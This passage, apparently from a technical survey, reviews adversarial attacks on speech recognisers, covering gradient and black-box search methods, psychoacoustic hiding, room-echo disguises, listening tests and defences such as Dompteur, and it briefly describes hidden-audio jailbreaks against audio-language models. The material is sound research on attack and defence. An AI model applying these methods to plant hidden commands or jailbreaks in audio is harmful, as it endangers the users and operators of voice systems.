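Here n is the number of samples and m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each sample is the same for a clip of any length, but the change in the score grows in proportion to the length.

Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and the attacker may change each sample by 10 units in a clip that peaks at 20,000. Changing one sample moves the score by 0.01, so changing all 80,000, each in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, moves it by 800. Random noise at the same level typically moves the score by only 0.01 × √80,000, or about 2.8, because its signs match those of the weights about half the time and most of the changes cancel. The computed perturbation therefore moves the score about 283 times as far, though a listener might not be able to tell the two apart.

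Goodfellow and colleagues found the same pattern in tests on handwritten digits. A linear model that misclassified 1.6% of 3s and 7s misclassified 99% after they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range in the direction the formula gives. Neural networks failed similarly. One misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, and training it on randomly perturbed images only reduced this to 86.2%, because random noise almost never points in the harmful direction. Training on computed perturbations reduced it to 17.9%.

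The argument assumes that the average weight stays the same as the input gets longer. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls this a mistake because the size of every vector changes with the dimension. It concludes that linear models don't have the problem. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) also cites experiments in which linear classifiers were robust.

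The objection is partly right. The attack depends on how large the shift is relative to the clean clip's score. If the samples have no particular relation to the weights, that score grows only with the square root of the length. For a clip with a typical level of 2,000, the score would be around 570 over five seconds, and a change of about 7 units per sample would cancel it. A one-second clip would need a change of about 16 units per sample. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not alter either of these per-sample changes, so it does not matter here that the size of the weights can vary. But training adjusts the weights to fit the signal. Where it succeeds, the clean score also grows in proportion to the length, and a longer clip gives the attacker no advantage. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general condition that small perturbations are enough when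 w·x is much smaller than the norm of w.

Another explanation is geometric. In 80,000 dimensions, about 95% of the points on a sphere of radius 1 lie within 0.007 of any given plane through its centre, so if a classifier's boundary is such a plane, nearly every input is close to it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a related result for a simple artificial dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Any model that makes some mistakes on that dataset must have a mistake close to the average input. Real speech fills the space of waveforms far less evenly, so it's unclear how much of this carries over. The geometric and linear explanations are compatible, and both concern only whether a small perturbation exists.

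### One step lowers the loss and then stalls

If a recogniser were linear, the attacker would need only one gradient. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their argument, moves every sample by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss for the target t:

x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x, for target t)

Carlini and Wagner tested a single gradient-sign step on DeepSpeech and found that it could make the transcript wrong but couldn't produce the attacker's target phrase. They plotted the CTC loss along the gradient-sign direction and along the straight line from the recording to an adversarial example they had already found. Close to the recording, the loss fell faster in the gradient-sign direction, but it soon levelled off. Along the straight line, it kept falling until DeepSpeech output the target phrase.

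They took this as preliminary evidence that linearity does not hold for audio, and attributed it to the cepstral transform and the many rounds of the recurrent network. That conclusion seems too broad. The image tests counted any wrong label as a success, and by that standard the single step works on audio too. The plot also shows a steep fall near the recording, as expected from the linear argument. It is safer to conclude that DeepSpeech is roughly linear over short distances, and that a chosen sentence usually lies further away.

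Goodfellow and colleagues had listed LSTMs, the recurrent units in DeepSpeech, among the designs that behave almost linearly. A single LSTM step can be nearly linear even when 250 in a row are not. DeepSpeech passes an internal state from each frame to the next, so a sample in the first frame affects the output of the last one through 249 intermediate steps. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by one factor for each step. If every factor were 0.9, only about four trillionths of the effect would remain, and if every factor were 1.1, the effect would grow 20-billion-fold. LSTMs keep the factors closer to 1 than this, but the factors still change with the input, so a gradient computed at the original recording becomes unreliable as the attacker moves away from it. The iterative attack therefore recomputes the gradient up to 5,000 times.

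The problem is also not convex. In a convex problem, the point halfway between two solutions is at least as good as the worse one, and gradient descent can't get trapped in a poor local minimum. Suppose one perturbation makes DeepSpeech output "cancel" one second into the clip, and another makes it output the same word half a second later. Their average contains both changes at half strength and may well not produce the word at either time. Each placement is a separate local minimum of the loss, and the search ends up in whichever one it reaches first.

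### Counting the alignments

It is possible to count the placements. Take a phrase of L characters with no doubled letters, spread over T frames. Each character occupies at least one frame, and there are L + 1 gaps before, between and after the characters that may hold any number of blanks, including none. The number of alignments is then the binomial coefficient

C(T + L, 2L)

This gives 3 for one character in two frames, as in the toy example earlier. It gives C(270, 40), or about 10⁴⁸, for 20 characters in the 250 frames of the five-second clip, and about 10⁶⁰ for 20 characters in a ten-second clip.

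The dynamic programming described earlier can still add up the probabilities of all the alignments, because those that reach the same point in the phrase at the same frame share one running total. Doubling the clip's length doubles this work but multiplies the number of alignments by a trillion.

Adding up the alignments doesn't select one, but the attacker eventually needs one. The finished recording produces a single set of probabilities for each frame, and a frame can't assign a probability of 0.9 to both "c" and "a". A perturbation that makes the target phrase likely therefore has to favour one alignment, or a small group of very similar ones. The gradient of the CTC loss weights each alignment by its share of the total probability, so it tends to favour the one that is already most probable. In the toy example, the leading alignment held 47% of the probability of "a" before the attack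 and 54% after it.

Checking every alignment is infeasible, so the second stage of Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps the alignment that the first stage reached. The alignment that leads early in the search isn't necessarily the one with the quietest perturbation. Their −38 dB is therefore the best result this search found, and quieter solutions may exist.

### The cost of a gradient without the model

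Everything so far assumes that the attacker can run the network backwards, which gives all 80,000 derivatives in one pass. Someone who can only submit audio and read a score g has to estimate the derivatives one at a time, by changing sample i by a small amount h:

derivative for sample i ≈ (g(x with sample i raised by h) − g(x)) ÷ h

Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) point out in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* that computing one gradient for a five-second clip takes 80,000 queries. At one query a second, that takes 22 hours. A search that computed 5,000 gradients would need 400 million queries.

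Better estimates help only under certain assumptions. Cai, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization*, cite a proof that, for any method that sees only noisy function values, the worst-case number of queries grows linearly with the number of variables, even on well-behaved convex problems. To avoid this, they assume that most derivatives are close to zero. Their method picks a random block of variables, changes all of them at once in random patterns, and solves for the few derivatives that would explain the results. The number of queries then depends mainly on how many derivatives are not close to zero, and grows only logarithmically with the total number of variables.

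Cai and colleagues tested this on an audio classifier by searching over wavelet coefficients, which describe the sound at several time scales, instead of samples. This deliberately raised the number of variables to more than 1.7 million but concentrated the useful changes in fewer of them. The attack produced the chosen label 97.9% of the time. In theory, going from 80,000 variables to 1.7 million takes only about a quarter more queries if equally few of them matter, so the number of samples is a poor guide to difficulty. But the test was easier than attacking a recogniser, because a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels and this one also returned its scores. The mean distortion was −6.32 dB, which on Carlini and Wagner's scale would mean a perturbation whose peak is nearly half the recording's.

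### Searching with scores: a genetic algorithm

Taori and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech without using its gradients, starting with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps a population of altered copies of the clip and scores each copy by its CTC loss for the target phrase. The best copies become parents, and each new copy takes about half its samples from each of two parents. The algorithm then adds random noise above 7,000 hertz, where people hear less well, to some samples. If the population stops improving, the algorithm makes these mutations more frequent, so that several small changes can build up before selection removes them.

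A genetic algorithm explores well but is inefficient near the end, when only a few specific samples still need to change. Taori and colleagues therefore switched to estimating gradients once the transcript was within two character edits of the target. They tested 100 randomly chosen samples per round instead of all 80,000.

Taori and colleagues ran the attack on 100 clips, each with a target of two common English words. Within 3,000 rounds, 35% of the attempts produced the exact phrase, and 22% did so within the first 1,000. The rest were often close, with an average of 2.3 wrong characters over all attempts. They report this as 89.25% similarity, but they divide the errors by the length of the original transcript, which overstates the similarity when the target is only two words long.

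Zheng and colleagues estimate that the method needs about 300,000 queries, fewer than it would take to estimate four full gradients of a five-second clip. That is few for what the method does, but the attack is still weak compared with Carlini and Wagner's, which succeeded every time with longer phrases. When Zheng and colleagues reran the genetic attack on DeepSpeech with 100,000 to 200,000 queries, it succeeded on one clip in ten.

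The bigger limitation is that the attack needs DeepSpeech's output probabilities to compute the CTC loss, and a commercial service may return only text. Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, used only transcripts and ranked candidates by how many edits separated each transcript from the target. This signal is coarse because most changes to the audio don't change the transcript. After at most 50 rounds, they often came close to the target without matching it exactly. For example, they got "I love" when aiming for "that I love you".

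### Searching with transcripts only: Occam

Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from the other end. Their attack, Occam, begins with a recording that the service already transcribes as the target phrase, made with an ordinary text-to-speech program. It then moves this recording towards the harmless original for as long as the transcript stays the same. The quantity to minimise is

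distance from the original, if the transcript is the target; infinity otherwise

The search starts with the target phrase, so it only has to remove as much of the spoken command as possible.

Occam first uses a binary search of 15 queries to find roughly where the transcript changes on the straight line between the two recordings. It then proposes new candidates by moving a little towards the original and adding random noise, and accepts any that are closer to the original and still give the target phrase. An evolution strategy called CMA-ES learns from the accepted steps which samples can vary more, and shapes the next round of noise accordingly.

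CMA-ES works poorly with tens of thousands of variables, so Occam, the attack by Zheng and colleagues, divides the waveform into groups of samples. It improves one group at a time while holding the others at their best values so far, a technique called cooperative co-evolution. Because nobody knows in advance which samples belong together, Occam tries four ways of grouping them, some based on time and others on chance or on how much each sample has been varying, and uses the more successful ones more often. It also doubles or halves the number of groups when a short trial suggests this would help.

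Zheng and colleagues tested Occam on five commercial speech services, with ten short commands such as "call my wife" and "open the door". They allowed 30,000 queries for each recording, or 10,000 on Google. Occam succeeded in all ten attempts on every service, but so did five rival methods, because all of these methods start from a recording that already works. Since the success rate doesn't show which method is better, the table compares how quiet the perturbation became, using the average signal-to-noise ratio for Occam and for an earlier attack that uses CMA-ES on the whole waveform at once.

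| Service | CMA-ES on the whole waveform | Occam |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 6.11 dB | 15.33 dB |
| Microsoft | 6.60 dB | 10.74 dB |
| Alibaba | 7.20 dB | 17.84 dB |
| Tencent | 9.14 dB | 16.70 dB |
| iFlytek | 6.50 dB | 11.22 dB |
| Average | 7.11 dB | 14.37 dB |

Occam's perturbations had less than a fifth of the power of those from the undivided search. The grouping of samples probably accounts for much of this, though the two attacks may differ in other ways. In a larger test on Alibaba, Occam also succeeded on all 60 commands, at an average of 17.27 dB. It also fooled speaker-recognition services from Microsoft and Jingdong, using 10,000 queries per target person and starting from a recording of that person.

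These perturbations are loud by white-box standards. At 14.37 dB, δ has about one twenty-seventh of the power of the original, whereas the targeted white-box attacks on wav2vec 2.0 described earlier reached 32 to 35 dB. Extra queries bring diminishing returns. On DeepSpeech, Occam reached only 13.80 dB on ordinary speech with 200,000 queries per recording. The commercial results date from 2021, and the providers have had years to replace the models behind those services.

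The search seems to be hard mainly because it combines a long input with an exact target sentence, which only a tiny fraction of possible waveforms will produce. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to length, comparing audio with small test images of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels. But a standard colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, almost twice as many as the five-second clip. Their untargeted tests also suggest that length is only part of the problem. With 200 queries, Occam made all five services produce a wrong transcript, at 29 to 40 dB, and the undivided search did almost as well, at 27 to 39 dB. The services and the kind of input were the same as in the targeted tests, but without a chosen phrase Occam needed at most a fiftieth of the queries and produced a much quieter perturbation.

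### Cheaper searches since Occam

Later work has tried to get more information from each query. In *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, Biolková and Nguyen (2022) fix the shape of the perturbation and raise its volume until the transcript changes. The volume needed usually varies smoothly with the shape, so an attacker can try to minimise it. They train a small neural network to predict this volume from past queries, then use the network's gradients, which require no further queries, to choose which shapes to try next.

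After 5,000 queries, the average perturbation peaked about 29.4 dB below the recording. When Biolková and Nguyen allowed a loud perturbation, about 100 queries were enough. These attacks were all untargeted. A rival method that searched only combinations of 100 random patterns produced perturbations almost 10 dB louder. It used a different optimiser, which may explain part of the difference, but the result suggests that reducing the number of variables at random discards many useful directions.

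In *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) reduced the number of variables in a more meaningful way, to one per speech sound. Their speech synthesiser represents each sound as a list of 512 numbers, and the variable controls how far that list is pushed towards random noise before the synthesiser produces the audio. They chose these values with an evolutionary search. For comparison, they ran the same search on the waveform, along with a white-box attack. They used 100 sentences, targeted Whisper's smallest model, and counted any change to the transcript as a success.

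| Attack on Whisper Tiny | Average queries | Average time | Transcript changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box gradient attack | 200 | 16 s | 100% |
| Search over speech sounds | 5,067 | 222 s | 98% |
| Search over the waveform | 7,039 | 362 s | 99% |

Searching over speech sounds used 28% fewer queries than searching the waveform, with wide variation between sentences. The synthesised attacks also scored much higher for naturalness on an automatic measure, averaging 4.47 against 2.11 for the waveform search, which often got its wrong transcripts by adding enough noise to drown out the speech. However, Wilbrand Peña and colleagues' method creates new synthetic speech, so it can't alter an existing recording of a real person. The attacker also can't control what the wrong transcript will be.

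Another approach is to compute most of the attack on a local model. *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, described in the previous section, computes its attack without querying the target. An attacker can also compute a perturbation locally and then refine it with queries. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) did this for an image classifier that returned only labels, and cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half the images needed no more than 12. A similar reduction is less certain for speech, where targeted perturbations have usually transferred poorly except between models with similar pretraining.

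The number of queries also affects how to read success rates. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared several ways of getting ten open models to comply with harmful requests. The most successful one tried many versions of the same spoken request and counted a success if any of them worked. An attack with many attempts will look stronger than an attack with one, so Feng and colleagues argue that papers should report the number of queries, the amount of computation and the delay alongside the success rate.

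### With and without the gradients

A longer waveform mostly helps a white-box attacker. Each step takes more computation, but one backward pass still gives the derivative for every sample, and the attacker can spread the change over more samples. Very short recordings can be harder to attack. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025), a universal perturbation worked less often on one-second clips. The remaining obstacles, the non-convex loss and the choice of alignment, make the perturbation louder than necessary but have rarely stopped the attack.

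The same quiet perturbations exist for a black-box attacker, but they are harder to find. Black-box attacks that target a chosen sentence have needed tens of thousands of queries and produced much louder perturbations. A speech service can make the search harder still by hiding its scores and limiting queries. With a cap of 1,000 queries a day, one of Occam's 30,000-query searches would take a month on a single account. The cap would barely slow an attacker who only wants a wrong transcript and needs 200 queries, and it wouldn't affect one who computes the whole attack on a public model.

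## Listening tests and limits based on human hearing

Gradient attacks produce perturbations that are small in decibels, but people can often hear them. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on another recogniser and played the results to listeners. 66% of them reported noise, compared with 19% for the untouched recordings.

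Attackers have responded by placing the perturbation where human hearing is less sensitive, instead of just making it smaller. Only listening tests with people can show whether this works, and the results depend a good deal on what listeners are asked.

### Why the peak level is a poor guide

A limit on the largest sample is the same throughout a clip, although a perturbation is easier to hear in quiet moments than in loud ones. If the five-second clip peaks at 20,000 and the perturbation peaks at 200, the perturbation's relative loudness is −40 dB. The speech easily covers it while the speaker is talking. In a pause, however, the room noise might peak at only 300, which makes the perturbation less than 4 dB quieter than the noise. The limit also ignores frequency, although the ear is much less sensitive to very low and very high sounds than to those in between.

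Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, asked 18 people to judge one-word commands with added perturbations. They concluded that the usual distortion measures do not reliably indicate what people hear. Earlier papers had treated anything below −32 dB as acceptable, but one perturbation at −40 dB on the companion web page is easy to notice. Its level is −19 dB when measured against only the background part of the recording. These perturbations were universal, meaning each was designed to work on any recording of a given word, and they have to be louder than ones computed for a single clip. In their first trials, Vadillo and Santana had found single-clip perturbations inaudible.

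### Computing a masking threshold

A loud sound raises the level that a quieter sound must reach to be heard. This effect, called psychoacoustic masking, is strongest at nearby frequencies and lasts for a few hundred milliseconds after the loud sound ends. MP3 compression relies on masking to discard parts of a recording that listeners won't miss. An attacker can use the same calculation to find where in a recording to add a perturbation that listeners won't notice.

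Qin and colleagues cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, and compute the level of each frequency in each window. They shift the decibel scale so that the strongest frequency counts as 96 dB, because the playback volume can't be known from the file. They then identify the maskers, which must be local peaks in the spectrum, loud enough to hear in silence, and the strongest components in their immediate neighbourhood. Each masker raises the hearing threshold around it by an amount that falls off at different rates towards lower and higher frequencies. The researchers combine these curves with the threshold of hearing in silence to get a single masking threshold θ(k) for every frequency k in the window.

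The perturbation should be inaudible if its level stays below the threshold θ(k) at every frequency. Suppose a vowel has a strong component at 1,000 Hz that raises the threshold at 1,100 Hz to 55 dB, while the threshold at 3,000 Hz is only 10 dB. A 50 dB perturbation would be hidden at 1,100 Hz but 40 dB above the threshold at 3,000 Hz. A peak limit would allow both perturbations or neither.

The threshold is based on a model of an average listener, and its decibel scale relies on a guess about playback volume, so turning up the volume can make a supposedly hidden sound audible.

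### Two ways to put the threshold into the search

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the thresholds to rescale the gradient. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source toolkit in which a neural network estimates the probabilities of speech sounds and a separate statistical model assembles them into words. At each step, they calculated how far the perturbation was below the threshold at every time and frequency. They converted this distance to a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplied the gradient by it, so changes were largest where the perturbation was furthest below the threshold and zero where it had reached the limit. A second factor, based on the threshold alone, favoured times and frequencies where masking was strongest. A tolerance λ let the perturbation exceed the threshold by a set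 number of decibels.

Keeping to the hearing threshold made the attack harder. In a test on 70 clips, the word error rate against the attacker's sentence was 1.43% without the threshold and 64.29% with it, at a tolerance of 20 dB. Schönherr and colleagues reduced the rate to 36.43% by first finding the alignment of the target sentence that best suited the recording, instead of spreading the sentence evenly over the clip. The average audible excess fell from 11.62 dB without the threshold to 5.49 dB with the threshold and the better alignment. With a tolerance of 40 dB and up to 5,000 steps, the attack produced the exact target in 98 of 100 speech clips.

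Their results also show how the signal-to-noise ratio can mislead. It favoured a tolerance of 20 dB over zero tolerance, by 21.76 dB to 19.38 dB, but the audible excess was lower with zero tolerance, at 3.05 dB against 5.49 dB. (The first pair of averages covers only successful attacks, so the comparison is approximate.)

Qin and colleagues added the threshold to the loss instead:

minimise ℓ(x + δ, t) + α · (average over k of max(level of δ at k − θ(k), 0))

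The second term, like Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, is zero once its condition holds, so making a hidden sound even quieter does not lower the penalty. In the example above, the perturbation adds 0 to the penalty at 1,100 Hz and 40 at 3,000 Hz.

Minimising both terms from the start worked badly, because a large perturbation is hard to push below the threshold while also changing the transcript. Qin and colleagues split the search into two stages. The first ignores masking and finds a small perturbation under an ordinary peak limit, which it gradually lowers. The second removes the peak limit and relies on the masking penalty alone, so individual samples may change by more than before if the speech hides the change. The weight α starts at 0.05. The search raises α every 20 steps if the attack is succeeding and lowers it every 50 steps if the attack is failing. On Lingvo, an encoder-decoder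 recogniser, the method produced the exact target sentence for all 1,000 recordings tested.

### What listeners heard

Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests over headphones in a soundproofed room. In the first, 22 listeners, none of them native English speakers, each transcribed nine original clips and nine attacked ones. Their word error rate was 12.59% on the original clips and 12.61% on the attacked ones, and nobody picked up the hidden sentence. The listeners also heard three perturbations played alone and recognised no speech in them.

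The second test measured quality with MUSHRA, a method in which listeners rate several versions of a clip from 0 to 100. The versions include the unlabelled original and a deliberately poor one, called the anchor, which here was an attack that ignored masking. The 27 listeners who remained after three were excluded rated the masked attacks significantly above the anchor, but usually below the original. The masked versions came closest to the original on a recording of birdsong, where they often scored above 80. So people could hear the perturbation in most clips, though it didn't stop them understanding the speech. Vadillo and Santana point out that MUSHRA is meant for moderate loss of quality, and that other tests are better suited to very small differences.

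Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and removed three who failed simple checks. Each person did 20 comparisons with headphones and could replay the clips. There were three versions of the test:

| Question | Clean recording | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Is this clip identical to the original? (yes) | 85% | 24% | 76% |
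| Which of these two is the original? (correct) | 50% by chance | 82% | 66% |

Masking made a large difference in all three tests. The first is the most relevant to an attack in practice, since a victim rarely has the original to compare with, and its gap between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. In the third test, however, listeners could sometimes hear the perturbation. If they guessed whenever they heard no difference, a score of 66% means that they heard one about a third of the time.

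The advantage mostly disappeared when Qin and colleagues made the perturbation robust to simulated room echo. Even with masking, 83% of listeners reported noise, against 6% for clean recordings. The figure for clean recordings had been 19% in the first study. Qin and colleagues attribute the drop to the obviously noisy clips in the second study, which made the clean ones sound cleaner. A listening test's result for one attack therefore depends partly on what else the listeners heard.

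Some studies test whether people can understand the hidden words, which is much easier for an attacker to pass than a test of whether people can hear the perturbation. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), 25 people listened to each of six attacked clips and tried to pick the hidden phrase from a list of eight. For five of the clips, only one or two people chose correctly, while guessing would give about three. The paper describes the perturbations as sounding like mere noise, so listeners could hear them without understanding them.

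### Listening tests from 2025 and 2026

The usual method for testing very small differences is the ABX test. A listener hears A and B, one clean and one attacked, and then X, a copy of one of them. The listener has to say whether X is A or B. Someone who hears no difference will be right about half the time.

*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested 15 audio and multimedia researchers with high-quality equipment on 12 such pairs. Their average accuracy was not significantly above 50%. This is some of the better evidence for near-inaudible attacks, because the listeners had trained ears. But their scores varied widely, and the study calls its support preliminary because a less conservative statistical test might have found a difference. The average can also be near chance even if one or two people hear the perturbation reliably.

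In *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), listeners were about a metre from loudspeakers set to about 70 dB. The study found no evidence that they could tell background sound alone from background sound with a hidden jailbreak, an instruction meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. The hidden signal is hard to hear because it lies near the upper limit of human hearing, so the result is little evidence of whether people can hear perturbations that depend on masking.

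*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) added ordinary speech to videos at several volumes and tested separately whether 16 people noticed the speech and whether they understood it. At the lowest volume reported, they missed the speech in 77.3% of ratings and never understood all of it, yet the attack's success rate against Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an audio-visual model, rose from 18.3% to 21.9%. At five times that volume, people noticed the speech in 69.6% of ratings but understood every word in only 4.3%, and the success rate was 32.3%. The success rate reached 54.7% only at a volume where everyone noticed the speech and most understood it. These attacks used no computed perturbation, and an optimised one may face a less steep trade-off between succeeding and going unnoticed.

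### Dompteur removes what people cannot hear

Defenders can use masking too. If people can't hear part of a recording, a recogniser shouldn't need it, so in *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) built a version of Kaldi that discards it. They accepted that attacks would still exist and tried to make them audible.

Dompteur calculates the masking threshold of the incoming audio and deletes every component that doesn't exceed it by at least Φ decibels. At Φ = 0 it deletes only sound predicted to be inaudible, and higher settings delete some audible sound as well. It also removes everything below 200 Hz or above 7,000 Hz. Eisenhofer and colleagues then trained the recogniser from scratch on the filtered speech. This training matters because ordinary Kaldi uses inaudible sound, and its word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74% when they filtered its input without retraining it.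 Dompteur's error rate was 6.10% at Φ = 0.

The earlier masked attack failed completely, because the filter deleted the places where it hid. Eisenhofer and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew everything about the system, computed gradients through the filter and could make the perturbation as loud as necessary. They used 50 clips and the target "send secret financial report". The ratios below are averages over successful attacks, computed in 16-millisecond segments:

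| System | Successful attacks | Signal-to-noise ratio | Added perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, masked attack | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB | – |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB | 5.35 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB | 13.42 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB | 15.85 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB | 24.33 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – | – |

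The paper's headline figure is that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 dB of perturbation on average. That average covers only the two attacks that succeeded at Φ = 12. The other 48 failed, which is the more important result. Most of the protection comes from removing sound that people can hear, since every attack succeeded with far less added noise at Φ = 0, where the filter removes only inaudible sound.

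Stronger filtering also reduces accuracy. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a Φ of at least 12 against a fully informed attacker, which adds at least 1.82 percentage points to the word error rate, or roughly a third more mistakes. At Φ = 14, the word error rate was 7.83%. These figures are for newspaper sentences read aloud, and the loss of accuracy could be greater for noisy or distant speech.

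For the listening test, 355 people recruited online used the MUSHRA method to rate six sets of clips, two each of speech, music and birdsong. Each set held the original, an anchor noisier than any of the attacks, a masked attack on ordinary Kaldi, and attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0, 6 and 12. The version of the clip explained 82.1% of the variation in ratings for speech, 76.1% for music and 69.2% for birdsong. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that Dompteur forces perturbations into the audible range. That is very likely true at high values of Φ. The analysis is weaker evidence about Φ = 0, because it included the clean original and the noisy anchor, which would produce a large effect by themselves.

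### Perturbations shaped as echo

Dompteur assumes that an audible perturbation will make people suspicious. Attackers have since tried to make audible perturbations sound ordinary. *AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) disguises them as the echo of a room.

An echo is a set of delayed, weaker copies of a sound. The pattern of delays and strengths is called the room's impulse response, r, and it is what a microphone would record after a single sharp click. Applying it to a recording is called convolution:

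x′(n) = r(0)·x(n) + r(1)·x(n − 1) + r(2)·x(n − 2) + …

Most attacks add a separate signal δ to the recording. AdvReverb instead changes the impulse response r, so the altered sound consists entirely of copies of the speaker's voice. It divides the recording into speech sounds and gives each its own impulse response, starting from one measured in a real room. Gradient descent then adjusts these responses until the model gives the output the attacker wants, with penalties for differing from the measured response or from how the recording would sound in that room. Short overlaps between the pieces prevent clicks. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on a keyword spotter, 97% on a speaker-identification model and 95% on wav2vec 2.0.

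Chen, Lu and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to listen through earphones and from a loudspeaker half a metre away, and to score how likely each clip was to be an attack. The equal error rate treats the listeners as a detector, so 0.5 means that they couldn't tell the difference:

| Attack | Clean clips used for comparison | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Peak limit | Original recordings | 0.07 |
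| Masking | Original recordings | 0.28 |
| Masking, adapted to Dompteur | Original recordings | 0.07 |
| AdvReverb | Recordings with natural echo | 0.37 |
| AdvReverb, adapted to Dompteur | Recordings with natural echo | 0.22 |

The third row supports Dompteur's central claim, since the attacks that got past the filter became easy to hear. AdvReverb did better because the filter isn't designed to remove an audible echo. But the comparison favors AdvReverb, because its clips were compared with recordings that already had an echo. That comparison is fair where listeners expect an echo, as with a voice command spoken across a kitchen. A listener who knows that the original was recorded in a quiet studio might notice the echo at once.

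Even with Φ at 8, the adapted AdvReverb succeeded more than 80% of the time. The filter also badly damaged the models' normal performance in these tests, probably because Chen, Lu and colleagues applied it to existing models without retraining them. Eisenhofer and colleagues had retrained theirs, so the tests did not quite evaluate Dompteur as designed. Attacks can also get around the filter without echo. *High Quality Audio Adversarial Examples Without Using Psychoacoustics* reports targeted attacks that still work after the inaudible parts are removed.

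### What a computed quality score can replace

Because listening tests are slow, many papers report computed scores. PESQ, the most common, compares an altered recording with a reference and predicts how people would rate its quality, from about 1 (bad) to 4.5 (excellent). NISQA makes a similar prediction without a reference.

AdvReverb shows how much a PESQ score can depend on the reference. Its score was below 1.90 against the original recordings, which suggests severe damage, but between 3.11 and 3.82 against the same recordings with natural echo. The first score mostly measures the echo, while the second mostly measures the attack. A PESQ score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states the reference.

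Automatic scores are most useful for ranking similar attacks over more clips than people could listen to. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) perturbs speech to protect speakers from automatic transcription. Its method scored higher than three rivals both on NISQA and among online listeners, whose average ratings were 1.35 to 1.75 points higher. Scores are less reliable across different kinds of sound. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) had 200 volunteers compare perturbed versions of music clips, drawn from a set of 18,000 pairs. Existing measures did not match their judgements well enough, so the paper trained a new one.

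An attacker can also optimise against a quality score computed by a neural network. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) made small perturbations that shifted such a model's predictions. Training the model on them cut the shift by more than half but did not remove it. If an attack used a quality score in its search, a good result on that score is poor evidence of what people hear. Quality scores also predict how pleasant or clear a recording sounds, and a listener can rate a clip as excellent but still notice something wrong with it.

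### Inaudible and undetectable are different properties

Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* that nobody can prove a perturbation imperceptible, because the proof would have to hold for every listener, volume and pair of headphones. They think an attacker only needs a plausible clip, meaning one that a person trained to spot abnormal recordings would accept as, say, a call on a bad line.

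In one listening test, online workers were given six labelled examples and then rated 30 clips, presented as attempts to log in by voice, as normal, abnormal or unsure. Of the 150 workers, 119 passed the checks. They rated a command hidden in a song as abnormal 93.7% of the time, since a song is out of place in a voice login. They also rated naturally noisy genuine recordings as abnormal 46.2% of the time. One attack with a clearly audible perturbation was rated normal five percentage points more often than those noisy recordings, though all the attacks at that volume seemed more suspicious to the workers than randomly chosen genuine clips.

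Recent attackers have largely accepted this view. *Hearing Without Noticing* (2026) chooses music to carry the command and tries to avoid drawing the listener's attention. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) explicitly aims to keep the recording usable, not to make the perturbation imperceptible. Its listeners rated the attacked audio 3.01 on average, just above the 3 it cites as acceptable.

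Conversely, some perturbations are hard for people to hear but easy for software to detect. The genetic attack by Taori and colleagues puts its noise above 7,000 Hz, where hearing is weaker. Ordinary recording equipment strongly reduces sound just below 8,000 Hz, the highest frequency that a recording with 16,000 samples per second can hold, so energy there is suspicious. Travers and colleagues ran the attack on a speaker-identification model and cut its accuracy to 31.3%. Removing everything above 7,000 Hz raised accuracy to 79.3%, and a cut-off of 6,500 Hz kept it above 90%.

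Software can detect some adversarial clips that sound plausible to people. Chen, Lu and colleagues tested a detector that adds noise and extra echo to a clip and measures how much the model's output changes. It separated AdvReverb clips from clean ones with an area under the curve between 0.91 and 0.95, although their listeners had struggled to tell the two apart. When the attack accounted for the detector, the area fell to between 0.55 and 0.73.

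## Detectors tested on attacks that ignore them

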